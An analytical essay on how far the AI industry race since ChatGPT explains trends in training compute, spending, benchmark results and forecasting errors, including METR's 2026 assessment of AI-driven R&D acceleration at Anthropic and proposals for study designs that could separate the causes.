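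Machine-learning researchers would probably have done worse. Steinhardt had found the 2025 forecast for MATH surprisingly high, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because AI was so far from solving it.

Scores on new tests can also jump without any change in the pace of AI research. Few people had tried MATH by 2021, so the early scores were weak evidence of what existing methods could achieve. A reader of Steinhardt's post gave the example of LAMBADA, a language test on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Forecasters who had studied such cases might have thought a high MATH score more likely.

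### Forecasts made after Minerva

Forecasts improved once people had seen Minerva. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his predictions for June 2023, and those on the forecasting website Metaculus were similar. Steinhardt (2023) found in *AI forecasting two years in* that the MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Progress on these tests in the first seven months of the race was therefore close to what he had expected before it began.

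Both 2023 results came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before the race. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, a participant in both the Hypermind contest and the XPT said they had skipped the MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's score. Since the XPT closed in October 2022, some of the progress the public saw in March 2023 evidently predated ChatGPT.

Some forecasters still underestimated progress after the first round. In July 2022, when Steinhardt published his own predictions, Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, although he had calculated that combining two existing advances should already give 74.2%. The result again fell far outside the predicted range.

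### The tournament's AI questions

The XPT asked about later dates, when the race had more time to affect models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
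| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The results clearly surprised the superforecasters but surprised the experts much less, since outcomes with a one-in-four chance happen often. Faster progress in language models would raise all four results, so they don't count as four separate failures.

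Some of the difference between the groups came from how well they followed the news. In the tournament's first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, because they had missed the news about Minerva. The Olympiad result is more likely to reflect something new. AI reached gold-medal level about ten months after the first reasoning models came out, which even the experts had thought unlikely.

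### Using forecasts as a baseline

The tournament's forecasters were too cautious about AI but too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution, which would make any progress look like an acceleration, therefore doesn't explain their errors about AI. The 2021 forecasts show that others shared this caution about AI well before the race.

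We can split the forecasters' errors at ChatGPT's release to see how much of each came before the race. The 2021 forecasters expected a MATH score of 21% in June 2023, which was about 49 percentage points too low. Their forecast for June 2022 was already 38 points too low, so roughly three quarters of the gap existed before the race. The superforecasters' spending forecast of $35 million was too low by a factor of 2.3 when OpenAI finished GPT-4, before the race, and by a factor of about 11 when it trained GPT-4.5. On a log scale, only about a third of that error came before the race.

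The race could therefore explain more of the surprise about spending than of the early surprise about capabilities. But these are single examples, and forecasts for later dates usually have larger errors even when nothing unusual happens.

The choice of forecaster matters even more. Cotra's figure for 2025 was almost 30 times the superforecasters' figure for the end of 2024, so spending during the race was roughly in line with her forecast but far above theirs. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, individual participants did no better across all the resolved questions than a simple rule that extended the current trend, which is a reason to trust the trend lines more than the tournament's expectation that spending would level off.

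Some forecasters in 2022, including some XPT participants, expected companies to compete and had already raised their forecasts to allow for it, so the forecasts from that year aren't predictions of a world without a race. If everyone had foreseen the race and its effects perfectly, progress would have matched the forecasts, however much the race had sped up AI.

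## Whether the race caused what the lines show

Nobody can observe how the years after 2022 would have gone without the race, so any claim about its effect depends on a guess about what companies would otherwise have done. This applies to the trend lines that stayed straight as well as those that bent.

### The money behind a straight line

Training compute for the largest language models has kept growing about 5x a year, but the race may still have affected it. Better chips supply only part of that growth, and budgets have to rise about 3.5x a year to supply the rest. At that rate, a $10 million training run becomes a $1 billion run in less than four years. A research department might find $10 million in its ordinary budget, but $1 billion has to come from backers who expect to earn it back. The race may have attracted those backers and so kept growth from slowing.

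How much this matters depends on how fast budgets would have grown without the race. The table shows some possibilities for July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4, assuming chips improved at the same rate in every case.

| Growth in budgets after GPT-4 | Growth in training compute | Largest run by July 2025, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5x a year | 2.5x |
| 25% a year, the growth of cloud companies' capital spending before the race | 1.9x a year | 4x |
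| Doubling every year | 3.0x a year | 13x |
| 2.6x a year, the growth that Grok 4 implies | 3.9x a year | 24x |

If budgets had stopped growing, the largest training run would have been about a tenth the size of Grok 4's. If budgets had doubled every year, it would have been about half the size of Grok 4's, a difference well within the error of the compute estimates. A straight trend line is therefore consistent with the race having had a very large effect or almost none.

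The largest companies could have afforded a $1 billion training run even without the race. It would have taken less than 2% of the $60 billion that Alphabet and Microsoft together put into capital spending in 2022. Experiments and other research were harder to fund, since OpenAI spent about ten times as much on them as on its final training runs in 2024. OpenAI had no search or office software business to fund that work, so it needed investors and customers.

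Customers have paid a growing part of training costs. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Revenue has grown about as fast as training budgets, or faster. But that shows the value of having a product rather than of having rivals, since a single company selling the only good chatbot would also have had revenue and could have charged more. Todd notes that competition from open-source models tends to push prices below what the models are worth to users. Competition gives companies a reason to spend more on the next model, but it also leaves them less money to spend.

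Capital spending bent upward while the compute line stayed straight, as we might expect if the race had funded the steady growth in compute. However, the cost of the largest single runs shows no clear bend, and much of the extra capital went into serving customers and running experiments. The spending figures therefore don't show that the largest runs would have stopped growing without the extra money.

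### What investors already believed

The main reply is that investors had decided to fund larger models before ChatGPT. The scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 let a company estimate how good a larger model would be before paying for it. GPT-3 then showed that a model built this way could write usable text and code.

Companies acted on this. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 and 2021. The hardware for GPT-4 cost about $800 million, and OpenAI finished the model's main training run three months before the race began. In January 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that language-model start-ups were already raising money at billion-dollar valuations and that products based on such models were earning hundreds of millions of dollars.

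This argument is convincing for one company and one generation of models. Someone had already paid nearly a billion dollars for equipment without a race. But Google also knew the scaling laws, had more money than OpenAI and had trained PaLM, yet it kept its chatbots private and barely raised its capital spending in 2023. Belief in scaling was evidently not enough to make every rich company spend. Without a race, Microsoft's investment might well have kept budgets growing for another year or two. It is much less clear that several companies would have reached the budgets of 2025.

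### How much earlier the money came

Christiano had led OpenAI's work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Some critics thought this work had sped up AI by making ChatGPT possible. The comment discussion under Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, became one of the few attempts to quantify ChatGPT's effect.

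One critic estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI research, because it started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion and supposed that it could vary by about half from year to year. Successful products might account for half of that variation, or $50–125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that amount, which seemed reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

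Christiano first called the $10 billion unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had such an impact because people had underestimated language models, and that they would have realized this soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought the critic gave one product too much credit, because OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, the transformer and GPT-3 had all influenced investment. But once he saw how broadly the critic defined AI investment, he was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%.

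They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release would speed up AGI (AI that matches people at most kinds of work). Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks. Including other effects, he thought holding back ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because they expected the money ChatGPT drew in to go more directly towards AGI than most AI spending.

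The size of the effect depends heavily on total spending. Another commenter calculated that $50 billion would pay for 55,000 staff and their equipment at a single company, and thought that was closer to what all the major companies together could spend in 2023. Later figures make this lower total look more realistic for frontier AI, since worldwide spending on AI chips was about $39 billion that year. An extra $10 billion would be a fifth of $50 billion, so if the effect grows in proportion, Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks becomes about two months, at the bottom of the critic's range.

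Neither estimate can be checked against the trend lines. When compute grows 5x a year, a four-week advance multiplies the whole line by 1.13 and a sixteen-week advance multiplies it by 1.64. Both increases are small compared with the error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the two advances would add about one point and four points, respectively.

Others in the discussion asked whether a rival could easily have replaced ChatGPT. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been built without RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it economically unviable. Another participant replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since older models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves the way Bing did. If so, another company could have released a good chatbot with simpler methods.

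Christiano and his critic were also discussing the effect of ChatGPT, not of the race. If Christiano is right that GPT-4 would have gotten people's attention anyway, then ChatGPT brought the race forward by about fifteen weeks at most. In that case, companies would have raced even without ChatGPT, and the race could still be why they spent so much in 2024 and 2025.

### Spending that would have come later

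Christiano also argued that slowing AI down early has less effect than it seems to, because companies that spend less now have more room to increase spending quickly later, when they realise what the models can do. He thought effects like this cancel most of the benefit of an early slowdown, and he preferred that the first transformative systems cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion.

The same reasoning applies in reverse to a race. Suppose companies will never pay more than $10 billion for a training run because they run short of cash, chips or electricity. Budgets that start at GPT-4's $40 million and grow 3.5x a year reach that limit after 4.4 years. If a race makes them grow 6x a year, they reach it after 3.1 years, when they are about five times as large as they would have been without the race. The slower budgets catch up sixteen months later. A chart would show an upward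 bend followed by a downward one.

We don't know where the limit is, or whether it stays fixed. A race might raise it by bringing in customers, and models trained sooner can speed up research. But the big technology companies' capital spending has been growing about three times as fast as their cash from operations, which is a sign of strain. If Christiano's argument holds, a fair estimate of the race's effect has to include the slower growth that follows, and the data stop too early for that.

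### Other causes and their dates

Some of the trend lines did bend or jump. Each change has at least one possible cause besides competition.

| Change | Date | Other possible cause | Date of that cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surge in chip sales | 2023 | Nvidia's H100 | Announced in March 2022, with first shipments later that year |
| Rise in Alphabet's and Microsoft's capital spending | Late 2023 to 2025 | Lower interest rates | First US cut in September 2024 |
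| More frequent record-setting models | From February 2024 | New companies catching up | Anthropic's first Claude in March 2023; xAI founded in July 2023 |
| Bend in the capabilities index | About April 2024 | Reasoning models | First released in September 2024 |
| Faster growth in time horizons | April to October 2024 | Reinforcement learning on longer tasks | Not public |

Interest rates are the weakest candidate explanation. The US Federal Reserve started raising its rate from near zero in March 2022, took it above 5% in 2023 and didn't cut it until September 2024, yet Alphabet and Microsoft increased their capital spending by 74% in 2024. Expensive borrowing may have deepened the lull of 2022 and 2023, which would make the recovery look steeper. But while spending was rising, high rates should have held it back.

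The H100 explains more, since Nvidia designed it before the race and some of the 2023 surge came from customers who had been waiting for it. But it was only slightly better value than the A100, so it doesn't explain why customers spent about four times as much on AI chips at the end of 2023 as at the beginning. The race is a good explanation for that extra demand, and the H100's release helps explain its timing.

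Reasoning models and new companies are harder to treat as alternative explanations to the race, because the race may have produced them. Statisticians distinguish a confounder, which moves the line independently of the supposed cause, from a mediator, through which the cause acts. Analysts should correct for confounders, but correcting for a mediator removes part of the effect they want to measure. Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models to test whether reasoning models could explain the acceleration. Nobody can use that result to rule out the race unless they also know that OpenAI would have developed o1 at the same time without competitors.

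New companies are probably a mediator in part. Anthropic was building models before ChatGPT, but xAI began eight months into the race.

It may not be possible to divide the credit. A commenter on Christiano's post gave the example of two founders who would never have started their company alone. Each can claim credit for the whole company, so their contributions add up to 200%. If the bend in 2024 required both better training methods and the money to apply them, each would account for the whole bend in the same sense, and there would be no single answer to how much of it was due to the race.

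### When AI began to speed up AI research

AI systems now help their developers write code and run experiments, which could accelerate progress even if competition stayed the same. But this help probably came too late to explain the earlier bends, including the one in spring 2024. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. In a later study, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial were 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones were 4% faster, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing from the experiment. Staff at AI companies may also benefit more than open-source developers.

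On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, compute and unreleased models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

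The measured part of this estimate comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR's result that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The baseline period before October 2025 starts at about the time of the 2024 bend, so METR appears to have found a second acceleration. However, METR warned that growth in the earlier years may have been unusually slow. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, so it may overstate improvement in messier work.

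METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It attributed roughly 80% of the current speedup to AI, but called that number very uncertain and thought other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff said they used AI mainly as an assistant rather than an independent researcher. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since respondents put little effort into their answers and an individual's speedup isn't the same as the company's.

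Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of ...". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the report's private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low. Using the same private figures, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, Anthropic put the speedup at 1.5x or more.

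These statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic was describing how much AI had sped up its research, while METR's 1.9x includes every cause. If AI accounts for 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9, its contribution is about 1.7x, which is still below two. The August report also covered models from July, whereas METR's estimate includes newer, unreleased ones. Adding those models raised the figure to 1.9x from the 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic document. Anthropic and METR agree less about what the results mean for safety. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

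Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

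Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by AI. If labour and R&D compute both double, progress doubles. If only labour doubles, progress rises by 46% (a factor of 2^0.55), slightly less than half the increase from doubling both. To double progress without extra compute, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once R&D compute is counted.

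His argument depends on Anthropic having expanded its R&D compute in step with AI's help. The company's accounts give this some support, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year. But that total includes the cost of serving customers, and money spent in the summer could have affected only the newest models.

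The dispute matters for the race because competition is one reason investors fund R&D compute. If Tadepalli is right, some of what looks like AI speeding up AI research comes from larger budgets. The race may also have contributed to AI's help, because companies that compete to build better coding models end up with better tools for their own researchers. From 2025 onwards, analysts will therefore find it increasingly difficult to separate the effects of competition from those of the AI tools it may have helped produce.

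### Studies that could separate the causes

The simplest test compares one company with its own earlier trend. Google suits this test because its managers declared a code red on a known date and it had already trained large models for years. Epoch AI found no decisive acceleration at Google in data up to May 2024. When it searched for the date of a break in Google's training compute, its best estimate was January 2018, almost five years before the code red, whether or not it allowed for a jump. The 90% intervals for the date ended in the first half of 2021.

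That counts against a large, early change at Google, but the test had little chance of detecting a later one because it ended before new data centres could have made much difference. Google also merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023. The merger could have put more chips behind a single model, and may itself have been a response to ChatGPT. A better test would need compute figures for Google's models from 2024 to 2026, which the company hasn't published. METR also used internal data to compare Anthropic with its own past, but the baseline begins in March 2024, sixteen months into the race.

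Another design uses a comparison group, such as AI for weather forecasting or for predicting the shapes of proteins. These fields use similar chips and methods but have no chatbots to sell. Economists call the calculation a difference in differences. With growth factors, it becomes a ratio:

effect of the race = (language models after ÷ before) / (comparison field after ÷ before)

Suppose compute for language models grew 5x a year in both periods, while compute in the comparison field slowed from 3x to 2x a year. The estimated effect would be (5/5)/(2/3), or 1.5, meaning that the race made the yearly growth factor for language models 1.5 times what it would otherwise have been, even though their line never bent. This design is therefore one of the few ways to test whether the race kept a straight line from flattening.

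Comparing language models with a field outside the race, such as weather models, requires that the two would have changed in the same way without the race. Such a pair is hard to find. Language models were catching up with the rest of AI until about 2020, so their compute grew much faster than that of other systems for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The race also affects the comparison field. Its effect will look too large if chatbot companies slow progress on weather models by buying up chips and hiring researchers, and too small if better chips and methods spread to weather models. Nobody appears to have run this comparison on training compute.

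Internal budget records would provide the most direct evidence. A researcher would need each company's spending plans for 2023 to 2025 as they stood in October 2022, then every later revision, with its date and the reasons managers gave. Comparing the old plans with actual spending would show how much changed, and the documents might show how often competitors were the reason. The reasons matter because Mark Zuckerberg, for example, placed Meta's chip order because of TikTok, not ChatGPT. The old plans would still be an imperfect baseline, since companies would have revised them after any good result, even without a race.

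METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company will sometimes open such records to outsiders. METR saw figures for training compute, staff numbers and spending on AI agents, and held about 15 interviews. But it was studying AI's effect on research, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Thezvi repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. A subpoena could also cover the plans from 2022, but only if lawmakers knew to ask for them.
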